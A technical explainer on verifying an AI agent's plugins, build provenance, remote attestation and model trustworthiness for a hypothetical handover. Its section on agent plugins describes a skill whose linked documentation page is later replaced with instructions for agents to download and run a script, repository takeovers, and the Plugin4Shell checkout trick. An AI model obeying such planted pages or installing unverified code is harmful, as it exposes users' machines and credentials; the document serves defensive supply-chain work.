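A signed hash also doesn't connect a compiled program to its source code. For that, the supplier needs a build record. The common format comes from in-toto, a framework that Santiago Torres-Arias and colleagues presented in 2019. Each record is an *attestation*, a signed statement about an event or state. It contains the compiled program's hash, the type of statement and the details. For a build, the details include the source repository, exact source version, build instructions and builder's identity.

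A project can also use in-toto to define the steps that its software must go through and who may carry out each one. The recipient then checks that the files leaving one step match the files entering the next, which reveals any swap in between. But an attacker who controls a builder can use it to sign a false record.

How much a build record is worth therefore depends on how hard it is to forge. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation, grades this. Version 1.2, from 2025, has separate levels for the build and for the source:

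| Level | Build | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The supplier provides a record of the build | The project uses a version control system |
| 2 | A hosted service runs the build and signs the record | The system preserves the full history and issues a record for each version |
| 3 | The service isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key out of their reach | The system continuously enforces the project's stated rules |
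| 4 | (no such level) | Two trusted people review every change |

A build level 1 record helps with honest mistakes, but anyone could have written it. At level 2, an attacker who replaces the program after the build won't have a record that matches the replacement. Level 3 also stops the project's own build scripts from stealing the signing key and using it to sign false records.

A genuine level 3 record can still be for the wrong program. An attacker can copy the plugin's repository, add malicious code, and have the same hosted service build the copy. The service will then sign an accurate record that names the attacker's repository. The recipient can detect this only by comparing the repository in the record with the one in its policy, and a tool that just reports "valid provenance" has not made that comparison.

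#### Sigstore and its public log

Signing keys are a weak point because developers lose them and thieves copy them. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids keys that last:

1. The signer logs in with an existing account, or a build service proves its identity automatically.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that links this identity to a new key for about ten minutes.
3. The signer signs the file's hash and discards the private key.
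4. Sigstore adds the signature and the certificate to a public log.

The recipient checks the signature, confirms that the identity is the expected one, and uses the log to confirm that the signing happened within the ten minutes.

The log is a tree of hashes. Each entry has a hash, each pair of neighbouring entries has a joint hash, each pair of pairs has another, and so on up to a single top hash that depends on every entry. To prove that an entry is in a log of a billion entries, the operator supplies about 30 hashes, one for each level, and the recipient uses them to recompute the top hash. The operator can't alter or remove an old entry without changing the top hash, and outside monitors keep copies of earlier top hashes so that they can detect such changes.

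A public log gives some protection against an attacker who targets the handover. Someone who steals the plugin author's account could sign a special version and show it only to the successor, but if the successor requires a log entry, the attack leaves a public trace. The log doesn't prevent the signing, though, and the author will discover the theft only by watching the log.

#### Signed models

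A published language model is a folder containing weights split across several files, settings and a vocabulary. The Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing format lists every file with its hash and puts one signature on the whole list. Covering every file matters because someone can alter the model's behaviour by changing a small settings file, without touching the weights.

A valid signature on the third-party model in the invented handover shows that its supplier released these exact files, but not that the weights are free of backdoors. The delegator should also check the file format, because some older formats for weights can run code when loaded. The safetensors format avoids this by storing only the numbers and a description of their layout.

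### Thompson's compiler

All of this assumes that the build turns the reviewed source into a program that does what the source describes. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed in the 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how a compiler can break this assumption without leaving anything for a reviewer to find. A compiler is the program that translates source code into machine code, and compilers usually translate their own source code too. The attack has four steps:

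1. Change the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the system's login program, it adds a secret password.
2. Add a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles its own source, it inserts both changes again.
3. Compile this source and install the result as the official compiler.
4. Restore the compiler's original, clean source.

The installed compiler puts the secret password into every new login program. If anyone rebuilds the compiler from the clean source, the installed compiler translates that source and adds both changes to the new compiler. Reading the source of the login program or the compiler does not reveal the attack. The attack was practical. In 2023, the programmer Russ Cox obtained the code from Thompson, published it and ran it.

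A build record doesn't help here, because a build service using this compiler would still sign an accurate record that lists the right repository, version and builder.

#### Reproducible builds

One safeguard is to have several parties build the program and compare the results. This works only for a *reproducible build*, meaning that the same source, instructions and tools always produce the same bytes. Ordinary builds often differ for harmless reasons. They may put the current time or the name of the builder's folder into the program, or process files in whatever order the disk returns them. Developers have to remove these differences one by one. Debian, a large Linux distribution, has done this for more than nine in ten of its packages.

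Suppose the company, the plugin's author and a stranger all build the same package and get the same hash. An attacker who had tampered with only one of the builds would have caused a mismatch, so the delegator doesn't have to trust any single builder. But if all three used the same compromised compiler, their programs would contain the same backdoor and the hashes would still match. Adding a fourth builder with that compiler would not detect this common-cause failure.

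#### Diverse double-compiling

David A. Wheeler's reply, *diverse double-compiling*, uses a second compiler. He described the method in a 2005 paper and proved it correct, under stated assumptions, in a 2009 dissertation. Let A be the compiler under suspicion, S its published source, and T the second compiler, which is for the same programming language.

1. Compile S with A. If A really came from S and the build is reproducible, the result is A again, byte for byte. A compiler with Thompson's backdoor also passes this check, because it reinserts the backdoor.
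2. Compile S with T, and call the result B. T chooses different machine instructions from A, so B and A will have different bytes. But B should behave as S specifies, just as A should.
3. Compile S with B, and call the result C.
4. Compare C with A, byte for byte.

If A is a faithful translation of its source, A and B are translations of the same program and must give the same output for the same input. Both receive S as input in steps 1 and 3, so their outputs, A and C, must be identical. If A has Thompson's backdoor but T doesn't, B has no backdoor, because a clean compiler built it from clean source. C then has no backdoor either, so it differs from A.

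A match shows that A is what its source S produces, with nothing added. Someone still has to read S to check that it is harmless, because a backdoor written openly in S would appear in both A and C.

The second compiler, T, must translate S correctly, but it can be slow, out of date or full of bugs that S doesn't trigger. It can even have a backdoor aimed at some other program. If T corrupted S in a different way from A, C and A would almost certainly not match, which would prompt an investigation. To produce a false match, T would have to make C identical to A, including A's backdoor, so T's author would in practice have to be working with A's attacker or be a victim of the same attack. The delegator can repeat the procedure with a third compiler, and the attacker would then have to have corrupted that one as well.

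The proof also assumes that S compiles the same way every time and doesn't depend on features that T interprets differently. The machine and the program that compares the files must also be trustworthy. A mismatch is therefore only a reason to investigate. Wheeler's first comparison for tcc, a small C compiler, failed because of ordinary bugs, one of which left junk bytes in stored constants, but he got a match after dealing with them. The method also produced a match for GCC, a large, widely used compiler, and detected a deliberate backdoor in a Lisp compiler.

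If the proof checker in the invented handover is Lean, the delegator can't use this method directly, because Lean's compiler is largely written in Lean and no second compiler for the whole language exists. The separately written kernels are a partial substitute. Nanoda, for example, is written in Rust, so a backdoor in Lean's compiler couldn't spread to it.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

In February 2024, a maintainer known as Jia Tan released a new version of XZ Utils, a compression package that most Linux systems include. Jia Tan had contributed useful work for more than two years. During that time, other accounts, probably run by the same attacker, complained about slow progress until the overworked original maintainer, Lasse Collin, shared control of the project.

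The release contained a compiled backdoor, hidden in files that looked like test data. A script extracted it during the build and linked it into the compression library. On several Linux distributions, the server that handles remote logins loads this library, and the backdoor let anyone with a particular private key run commands on the machine without logging in. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it in late March after noticing that logins were taking half a second too long. Some distributions had already included it in their testing versions, but it had not reached most stable versions.

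Jia Tan was the project's legitimate maintainer, so the signature on the release was genuine. Even if a distribution had built the package reproducibly with a compiler that had passed Wheeler's test, and had signed an accurate record of the build, the library would still have contained the backdoor.

A strict policy would have caught this version of the attack, because the script that started the extraction was in the release archive but not in the public repository. The backdoor would have stayed inactive in a build made directly from the repository. But Jia Tan had the authority to change the repository and could have put the script there too. SLSA's highest source level, which requires two reviewers for every change, would have made the attack harder, though someone already running several fake accounts might have gotten one of them accepted as the second reviewer.

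### Three failures in agent plugins

In 2026, the security company AIR published three cases of reviewed skills or plugins whose content changed after the review. AIR sells products that address this problem, and it says in *Plugin4Shell*, its account of the third case, that its customers were not affected. Nobody else has confirmed AIR's counts of affected agents. The methods are much better supported, because outsiders or vendors have at least partly corroborated each one.

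#### A harmless skill with a replaceable link

In June, AIR wrote a skill called brand-landingpage, which was supposed to design a web page with Google's tool Stitch. According to The Hacker News (2026), the company submitted it to a skill collection with about 36,000 stars (user bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity). The maintainers accepted it after a few days, and AIR then advertised it on Instagram.

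The skill's files contained nothing malicious. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, found in them the kind of instructions a competent author would write for any new tool. The agent was to treat the tool's documentation as the ground truth, install whatever was missing and not bother the user with the details. But the link to the documentation led to a domain AIR controlled. At first the page there showed Google's real documentation, and every scanner AIR tried passed the skill. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent back the user's email address, which let AIR count about 26,000 agents.

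The review covered the package but not the page that the package told the agent to obey. Reading the page would not have been enough, because it was harmless at the time. The second step was also missing for the page, which was not pinned. A hash of the skill's files covers the page's address but not its contents.

Other findings support the method, though not the number. The Hacker News reports that three weeks earlier Trail of Bits, another security company, got past the same kinds of scanner by adjusting its malicious skills until they passed. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes criminals who also waited until after the review, copying existing skills and only later adding code to steal credentials. Hoppe found AIR's skill still available on September 23, three months after AIR explained the trick.

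#### Skills in abandoned repositories

Many marketplaces store only the address of a skill's GitHub repository, and the agent downloads the skill from there. If the repository's owner changes their account name, GitHub forwards the old address to the new one. But if someone else then registers the old name and creates a repository at the old address, the forwarding stops and the marketplace's entry leads to the new repository. GitHub blocks this only for repositories that have passed a certain number of downloads.

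AIR reports that 925 skills could be taken over through the repositories behind them, and that 134,000 agents were affected. Holzbauer and colleagues had already found the same weakness independently, on a smaller scale. They registered the abandoned account names and entered the old repository names on GitHub's form to see whether GitHub would allow them, but did not create the repositories. They found seven vulnerable repositories, which 121 skills depended on. Half of the affected skills on Skills.sh had at most 25 downloads, but one had 2,032. The researchers tested only repositories with at least five stars, so they probably missed other vulnerable ones. They have kept the account names so that nobody else can use them.

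Here too, the marketplaces had not pinned the reviewed version. They identified each skill by its address, which can pass to a new owner. With a pinned hash, the download would have failed, because the new owner's repository would not contain the reviewed version.

A signature might not have helped, because if the policy accepts anything signed under the account name, it also accepts signatures from the newcomer who now owns that name. Sigstore's certificates for GitHub builds also include numbers that permanently identify the account and the repository, and a stricter policy checks those. Holzbauer and colleagues recommend that marketplaces distribute their own fixed copies of skills, as ClawHub already does.

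#### Plugin4Shell

In the third case, the marketplace had reviewed and pinned the plugin correctly, and the agent still installed something else. The flaw was in four coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. They fetch plugins with Git, the standard version control system, in which every version has a hash of 40 characters. The attack goes like this:

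1. A plugin's author, or someone who has taken over the repository, publishes a harmless update. The marketplace reviews it and pins its hash.
2. The attacker creates a branch, a separately named line of development, and names it with exactly those 40 characters. The attacker puts malicious code on it and makes it the repository's default branch.
3. The agent copies the repository and asks Git for the pinned hash. Git's checkout command looks for a branch with that name first, finds one, and puts the malicious code on the disk.
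4. The agent reports that it has installed the pinned version.

In Gemini CLI, the branch name that works is FETCH_HEAD, Git's label for whatever it has just downloaded. Claude Code and Codex update plugins by default without any action from the user.

The agents had skipped the fifth step. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) gives a one-line fix that checks which version is on the disk and stops unless it matches the pin. Each agent's installer was also part of the trusted base for every pinned plugin, though few users would have thought to list it.

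AIR found the flaw in May, told all four vendors in June and published it on September 17. The status below combines AIR's account with a comparison that Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) made with the vendors' own pages on September 27:

| Product | Repair | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179 | Anthropic confirmed it to AIR on June 17, but the release notes don't mention it |
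| Codex | Version 0.146.0 | OpenAI's change log lists "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts", and AIR verified the repair on August 12 |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | Digital Matters found no relevant entry in the change log |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring the product |

The flaw is narrower than AIR's headline about "millions of agents" suggests. GitHub doesn't allow branch names that look like a version's hash, so for three of the four agents the attack works only on plugins hosted elsewhere, such as on Bitbucket or a company's own server. Sakis (2026) explains this limit in *Plugin4Shell* and adds that nobody had reported a real attack by September 21. The only response Sakis could find from GitHub was that it blocks such names, which doesn't protect Copilot plugins hosted elsewhere. AIR also calls the flaw the first supply-chain vulnerability for AI agents, which is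 hard to reconcile with the takeovers that Holzbauer and colleagues had described in May.

### What this means for the plugin

In the invented handover, the delegator can carry out most of the procedure for the plugin's files. It should read the instructions and the script, and follow every link in them. If the instructions refer to an outside page, the delegator can save a copy, point the instructions to it, and review both. The reviewed files should then go into the company's own repository, so that someone who takes over the author's repository can't change them.

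The pin should be a signed list with a SHA-256 hash for every file. Git normally uses SHA-1, an older hash function for which researchers produced two different files with the same hash in 2017. Git's implementation of SHA-1 detects the known form of that attack, but the SHA-256 hashes are still worth adding because they take very little compute.

The plugin's script also downloads packages from a registry, and each needs an exact version and a hash. If a package contains compiled code, the delegator should ask for a build record at SLSA build level 3 and check that it names the expected repository. Many packages will have no such record. The delegator can build those from source or list them as unverified.

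At the start of each session, before the agent loads the plugin, a small separate program should recompute the hashes and stop if any file has changed or isn't on the list. The check for unlisted files would catch a library like the one next to the Notepad++ updater. The program must not be part of the plugin, and the agent's own report of a clean installation can't replace it, as Plugin4Shell showed. If the successor runs in Claude Code or Codex, it also needs the repaired version or a later one.

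Automatic updates have to be off, because every update is new software that nobody has reviewed. This also delays security fixes, so the successor should check for updates on a fixed schedule, review the differences and sign a new list. The signing key should stay outside the successor's session, or a malicious plugin that gets in once could approve its own next version.

The procedure doesn't cover the remote tool server, because nobody can review its answers about package versions in advance. The successor can use these answers as suggestions about where to look, but a new package version should go through the same five steps as the plugin before it gets into a release.

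## Verify the machine the successor will run on

The successor can recompute the plugin's hashes, but the results are only as reliable as the machine that computes them. In the hypothetical handover, the rented GPU server is in a building nobody from the company has visited. Someone who controls the server's software could install a proof checker that accepts false proofs and make the server display the genuine checker's hash.

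*Remote attestation* avoids relying on that software. Hardware in the server signs a statement about the programs the server has started. A different machine has to check the statement, because whoever controls the server could falsify the result of a check that ran there. The successor runs on that server, so it can't do the check itself, and the delegator has to arrange it before the successor starts.

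### From a key in the chip to a released secret

In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334, Internet Engineering Task Force), Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues name the roles in this procedure. The rented server is the *attester*, and a program on the company's own hardware is the *verifier*. The *relying party*, which acts on the verifier's result, is here a small service that holds the project's decryption keys. The chip's maker is the *endorser*, which vouches for the hardware. The delegator provides the *reference values*, the results that the right software should produce.

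1. During manufacture, the maker puts a secret into the chip that no ordinary software can read. The chip derives a signing key from it, and the maker issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the server starts, a small program in read-only memory computes the hash of the next program before running it. This hash is a *measurement*. The next program measures the one after it, and so on.
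3. The hardware adds each measurement to a register by the rule new = hash(old, measurement). Software can't write a value of its choice into the register, and only a restart clears it.
4. The verifier sends a random number that it has never used before.
5. The hardware signs a report that contains the register and the random number.
6. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the random number, and compares the register with the reference value.
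7. If everything matches, the key service releases the secrets.

Suppose the server starts two components, an operating system with measurement 42 and a proof checker with measurement 17. Real measurements have 256 bits or more, but this example uses small numbers and a toy hash to keep the arithmetic simple. Let hash(old, m) be the last three digits of (3 × old + m)², and let the register start at 0.

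- The start-up program measures the operating system. 42² is 1,764, so the register becomes 764.
- The operating system measures the proof checker. 3 × 764 + 17 is 2,309, and its square is 5,331,481, so the register becomes 481.

The delegator did the same calculation in advance and recorded 481. If an attacker swaps in a proof checker with measurement 18, the register ends at 100. Loading the two original components in the opposite order gives 281.

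The false checker can't hide its own measurement, because the operating system recorded it before the checker ran. It can only add another measurement to try to turn 100 back into 481. This is easy with the toy hash: adding a measurement of 9 works, because 3 × 100 + 9 is 309, and the square of 309 ends in 481. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256. The attacker could also replace the operating system with one that records 17 for the false checker, but the start-up program would already have measured the replacement.

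The random number stops an attacker from reusing an old report. The report must also be tied to the connection that will carry the secrets, so the measured software usually generates a new key pair and includes a hash of the public key in the report. The key service then encrypts the secrets with that public key. All Systems Go!'s *Disk encryption using attestation for Confidential VMs* (2026) describes a key service that releases the key to a server's encrypted disk only after verifying the software requesting it.

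### Three kinds of hardware

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip, or an equivalent part of the processor's firmware, with registers and a signing key. As Birkholz and colleagues explain, a TPM doesn't collect measurements itself, so other components have to send them. Linux can measure each file when a program opens it, but *TPM-Attest* (2026) confirms by experiment that this misses code injected into a running program's memory. A TPM also doesn't stop the cloud company from reading the server's memory.

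Protected virtual machines are meant to prevent that. A cloud company usually divides a physical machine into several virtual machines, using a program called a *hypervisor* that can normally read all their memory. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX encrypt each virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD's version measures a virtual machine. A separate processor on the chip loads the virtual machine page by page, each time hashing the previous result together with the page's contents, address, type and permissions.

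In a typical setup, this covers the firmware, the operating system's kernel, the start-up options and the initial state of the processor. It doesn't cover files that the virtual machine later reads from disk, which would include the proof checker and the model's weights. The usual solution is to put a hash of the entire disk into the start-up options and have the operating system check every block against it. TDX also has registers that the virtual machine can extend after it starts.

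A measurement that leaves out part of a virtual machine can miss a serious attack. The host gives each virtual machine tables that describe its hardware, and these can contain small programs that the virtual machine's operating system runs. In 2025, Satoru Takekoshi and colleagues used such tables to inject code into protected virtual machines whose measurements didn't include the tables.

Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre GPUs produce reports signed with their own keys. The reports cover the GPU's firmware and settings but not the model that runs on it, so the verifier also needs a report from the CPU.

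| Technology | What it measures | Hides memory from the hypervisor | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM | Whatever other software sends it, usually start-up programs and files | No | Almost none |
| Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | The virtual machine as loaded, plus later additions on TDX | Yes | Usually under 10%, more with heavy disk or network use |
| Nvidia confidential computing | GPU firmware and settings | Yes, together with a protected virtual machine | Under 7% for most language-model requests |

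The Nvidia figure comes from tests on H100 GPUs by Jianwei Zhu and colleagues in 2024. Most of the delay came from encrypting data as it moved between the CPU and GPU, so the delay nearly disappeared for large models and long texts, which need more computation per byte transferred.

With a protected virtual machine, the delegator no longer has to trust the hypervisor, the host's operating system or the cloud company's administrators, but it does have to trust the chip maker's manufacturing, firmware and key management. Asad and colleagues describe this as trading trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one. They also stress that a measurement is "identity, not behavior", so a virtual machine with a backdoor still produces a valid report. A server running the version of Lean's kernel that accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture would also produce a valid report if the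 delegator had recorded that version. The reference values are only useful if they come from reviewed software with a reliable build record.

### Apple's public log of server software

A company with millions of users can't ask each of them to keep a list of reference values, so Apple publishes the list. Its Private Cloud Compute servers use Apple's own chips to run the AI features that are too demanding for a phone. Apple's central promise is that a device will send data only to servers that can attest to running publicly listed software (quoted in Willison, 2024).

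Apple records the measurement of every production release in an append-only log and makes the software images available to researchers. Before sending a request, a phone obtains attestations from several servers and checks that their measurements are in the log. It then encrypts the request so that only servers that passed this check can read it.

An attacker inside Apple could still write a malicious release, but would have to publish its measurement before any phone would use it. The log ensures that researchers can examine the same software that handles users' data, though it doesn't show whether that software is good. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* also describes sending requests through a relay that another company runs, which hides the user's network address. An attacker who has compromised one server then can't easily steer a particular person's requests to it.

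Apple is still the endorser, and it also writes the software and runs the servers. The log doesn't reveal a change to the chips. Apple photographs the hardware components in high resolution before sealing each server, and an outside observer monitors further checks when the servers arrive at the data centre. A small company renting a single server can't demand comparable checks.

### Cheap attacks on the memory bus

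In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an *interposer*, a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot. Another followed in September 2026. In the table below, SGX is an older Intel technology that protects individual programs, and DDR4 and DDR5 are generations of memory.

| Attack | Equipment | Systems affected | Effect on attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
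| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | An altered AMD virtual machine can pass as the original |
| WireTap (2025) | Under $1,000 | SGX with DDR4 | The attacker extracts a signing key in under 45 minutes and forges reports |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | The attacker extracts an Intel signing key and forges reports |
| DDRop (2026) | A "low-cost" board | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | The attacker forges TDX reports |

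The attacks of 2025 exploit a shortcut in the encryption. The same data at the same address always has the same encrypted form until the encryption key changes (*TEE Anchor*, 2026). Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, used this to steal an Intel signing key. To sign something, Intel's software builds a table of numbers and then looks up entries in an order that depends on the signing key. The interposer records the encrypted entries when the software writes the table and recognises them when the software reads them back, which reveals the order and therefore the key.

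With that key, the researchers could sign a report for a machine with no protection, and the report received Intel's highest status, "UpToDate". They could also present a genuine Nvidia report from someone else's GPU as their own. On AMD's newest chips, they extracted other signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine, even though AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor.

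*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) instead describes an attack that makes the memory module discard some of what the processor writes. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly, so the processor accepts it as current. On TDX, the attack switched a protected virtual machine into debug mode and forged its reports. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the attacker needs both the interposer and control of the server's software. The cloud company controls that software and has the physical access needed to install an interposer.

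#### Does physical access count?

In its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel maintains its earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD plans no mitigation for the same reason, according to *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). A software update would not be enough anyway. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption of existing chips by updating their microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor.

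Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly the threat secure enclaves are supposed to cover. The makers did document that their protections exclude it, and Asad and colleagues argue that the attacks confirm this exclusion was right. But by Asad and colleagues' own account, the company that operates the hypervisor usually also owns the building, so a customer who doesn't trust the company to run the hypervisor still has to trust it with physical access to the machine.

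The exclusion still leaves useful protection. An administrator who can log in to the hypervisor from home can't attach a circuit board from there, and large data centres have guards, cameras and biometric locks. Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google, defends the more modest aim of making it too expensive to force a cloud company to hand over a customer's data. But KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, names maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes to the hardware.

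Guards also protect only the machines in their own building. A key stolen from a server in someone's garage can sign a report for a machine that doesn't exist, and a verifier that accepts any genuine Intel chip will accept that report. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* shows that a report may reveal little about where a machine is. Google publishes the firmware for its TDX virtual machines, so anyone with the right processor can run it in a basement and produce a report that looks the same as one from Google's data centre. Amazon's and Microsoft's reports do carry a signature from the cloud company. Intel has designed a similar endorsement for any company that operates its chips, but the tools for it had not shipped when the post appeared.

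### Attacks that need only software

The exclusion of physical attacks doesn't cover several of the 2026 results on AMD chips, because a malicious host can carry them out remotely.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret used to derive the signing keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. AMD derives a different key for each firmware version by hashing this secret repeatedly, with fewer repetitions for newer versions, so an old version can't work out a newer version's key. Shen and Qin used a flaw in the security processor's start-up code, which is permanently built into the chip, to run their own firmware on that processor. They couldn't read the secret's 256 bits directly, but the chip let them permanently change any bit from 0 to 1. They set one bit at a time to 1 and restarted the machine. If its signing key changed,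 the bit had been 0.

Someone with the secret can forge a report for any firmware version, including the latest. AMD said no action was necessary, because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. That doesn't help a tenant much, since no update can change the start-up code in existing chips. A verifier can protect itself by refusing all Milan chips, because AMD certifies each processor family through a separate intermediate key, and a stolen Milan secret can't produce a valid report for a newer family.

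In September, *Mior* (2026) described another way to forge AMD reports. During start-up, the host redirects the security processor's memory traffic to a device that the attacker controls. The start-up checks pass, but the table that should protect each page of memory remains uninitialised. The hypervisor can then read and change a protected virtual machine. *SKYFALL* lets privileged software on the host recover a protected machine's data from leftovers in the processor's cache, but it doesn't forge reports.

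The connection to the machine is another weak point. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which tested seven ways to link an attestation report to an encrypted connection. None prevented an attack in which the client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. The protocol checks which software is running, but not which server is running it. Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp was among the affected systems.

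AMD's current firmware checks at start-up for the memory trick behind BadRAM, a predecessor of Battering RAM, and includes the result in its reports. The newest report format also lists which security mitigations were active at launch and which are active now. A verifier should require these protections to be active, because a recent firmware version doesn't show that they are on. None of these measures fixes the encryption shortcut that the interposers exploit.

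### Chips that miscalculate

A server can run the right software and still give wrong answers. *Silent data corruption* is a hardware error that changes a result without causing a crash or warning. Error-correcting memory catches most flipped bits in storage, but not a wrong multiplication. In 2021, engineers at Meta described a processor on which one core computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. Most other calculations on the same core were correct.

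The measured rates are low for one machine but significant for a large fleet:

- In 2021, Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported a few faulty cores per several thousand machines.
- In 2023, Shaobu Wang and colleagues tested more than a million processors at Alibaba and found 3.61 faulty ones per 10,000.
- In 2024, Meta reported on 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs. It attributed 6 of 419 unexpected interruptions to silent data corruption.

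At Alibaba's rate, a server with two processors has about a 1 in 1,400 chance of containing a faulty one. If Meta's GPUs are typical, a server with eight of them has roughly a 1% chance of such an error in six months. This estimate counts only errors that stopped the work and that engineers traced to their cause, so the true rate may be higher.

Attestation can't detect these faults, since the measurements are correct. Test programs with known answers find some of them, and the successor should run such tests before important work and at regular intervals. But many faults appear only with particular instructions, data or temperatures, so a chip can pass a test and still fail later. Repeating the calculation on the same core may reproduce the error. Repeating it on a different physical machine is much better, and a check like Freivalds's for matrix products takes far less computation than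 a full repetition.

### Chips that someone has altered

A *hardware trojan* is a deliberate, hidden change to a chip's circuits. It could weaken the chip's random numbers or leak its signing key, and the chip would still produce valid reports.

Ordinary tests are unlikely to find a trojan that waits for a rare trigger. In 2016, Kaiyuan Yang and colleagues built a chip with a tiny extra circuit that stores charge each time a certain unusual event happens. If the event repeats quickly enough, the charge builds up and gives the attacker's program full control of the processor. Otherwise, the charge leaks away.

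A trojan may not need extra parts. In 2013, Georg Becker and colleagues showed how to weaken a random-number generator modelled on Intel's by changing only the chemical treatment of existing transistors. The wiring looked the same, and the generator still passed its built-in tests. A year later, Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues showed that an electron microscope can reveal such changes.

In the most encouraging study, from 2023, Endres Puschner and colleagues compared microscope images of four chips with slightly altered design files and detected 37 of 40 differences. All three misses were on the chip with the smallest features, made in a 28-nanometre process, and current server processors have much smaller features. The method also requires the maker's design files, and it destroys the chip, so it can show that a sample was clean but can't verify the processor in the rented server.

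The delegator therefore has no practical way to rule out a trojan. Using chips from different makers helps with correctness, because an attacker would have to alter both designs to produce the same wrong answer. It doesn't protect a secret that both chips receive.

### Terms for the rented server

The company should rent a machine with a protected virtual machine and GPUs in confidential mode, and exclude AMD's Milan generation. The measured image should contain the operating system, the proof checker and the software that serves the third-party model, with hashes that cover the disk and the model's weights. The verifier and the key service should run on the company's own hardware, because a cloud provider's attestation service, though convenient, can't prove that the provider hasn't tampered with the server.

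Before the handover, the delegator should record the identity numbers of the server's chips, and the verifier should accept only those chips. An attacker then can't use a key stolen from another machine to impersonate this one. If the cloud company hides the number, as some do on AMD machines, the delegator should ask for a signed statement of who holds the hardware. If the cloud company moves the project to another machine, the check will fail until someone at the company approves the new chips.

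The successor should request a new report after every restart and firmware update. A report on a virtual machine describes how it started, so a clean report doesn't rule out a break-in after startup. Restarting regularly from the measured image clears changes that exist only in memory. The keys should also be separate, so that a server that only needs to check public proofs never receives the key to unreleased code.

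Even with all this in place, the evidence is stronger for some properties than for others. The correctness of proofs depends least on the server, because the successor can rerun the checker at a second cloud company with a different make of processor. A second company doesn't help with secrecy, because every additional operator that holds a secret is another place it can leak, as *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out. Attestation doesn't guarantee availability, since the cloud company can always switch the machine off, so the project needs a backup and a second place to run.

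Attestation protects the secrecy of unreleased code well against ordinary administrators and other customers. The delegator should record as an assumption that the code will also stay secret from a cloud employee who has physical access and a reason to target this project. Code that the company cannot risk leaking should stay off the server.

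## Decide how far to trust a model that cannot be read

The hash of the third-party model's weights shows that the successor has the file the supplier released, and rechecking a sample of the server's output can show that this file produced the answers. The delegator still doesn't know how the model will behave. Nobody can read its weights as a reviewer reads the plugin's script, and no specification covers everything the successor might ask of it. The delegator can only try the model on examples and look for traces of tampering.

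### What a clean test run establishes

The failures that matter are ones the proof checker can't catch, such as code that passes the project's tests but contains a security hole. Suppose the delegator tries the model on n tasks drawn at random from the kind of work the successor will do, and finds no such failure. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e⁻ᵖⁿ, which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, since a model with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such samples.

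After 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. If the successor calls the model 50,000 times, a failure rate at that bound would produce about 50 failures. A bound of one in a million takes 3 million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one of them fails. The trials have to be independent. Three thousand rewordings of the same 30 tasks give little more evidence than 30 trials, for which the bound is about 10%.

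*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) shows that very low failure rates take too long to confirm by testing. Life-critical software may have to keep its chance of failure below one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. At that rate, a single failure would take about 1.14 million years to appear on average, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Extrapolating from the improvement after each bug fix also takes too long. For one program, the trend predicted that 23 fixes would reach the target, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

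Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive an input in use but run quickly in tests. A program that gets one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test would need only 16 days of testing. Language models partly fit this description, since a GPU can process many test prompts at once. But someone also has to judge each answer, and Butler and Finelli note that this often takes much longer than producing it.

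The proof checker could judge millions of test drafts, but the successor hardly needs a bound for proofs because it can also run the checker on every real draft. A bound would be more useful for code, where a reviewer has to look for subtle flaws. An AI reviewer that overlooks half of these flaws doubles the bound, and one that always overlooks a certain kind leaves that kind untested.

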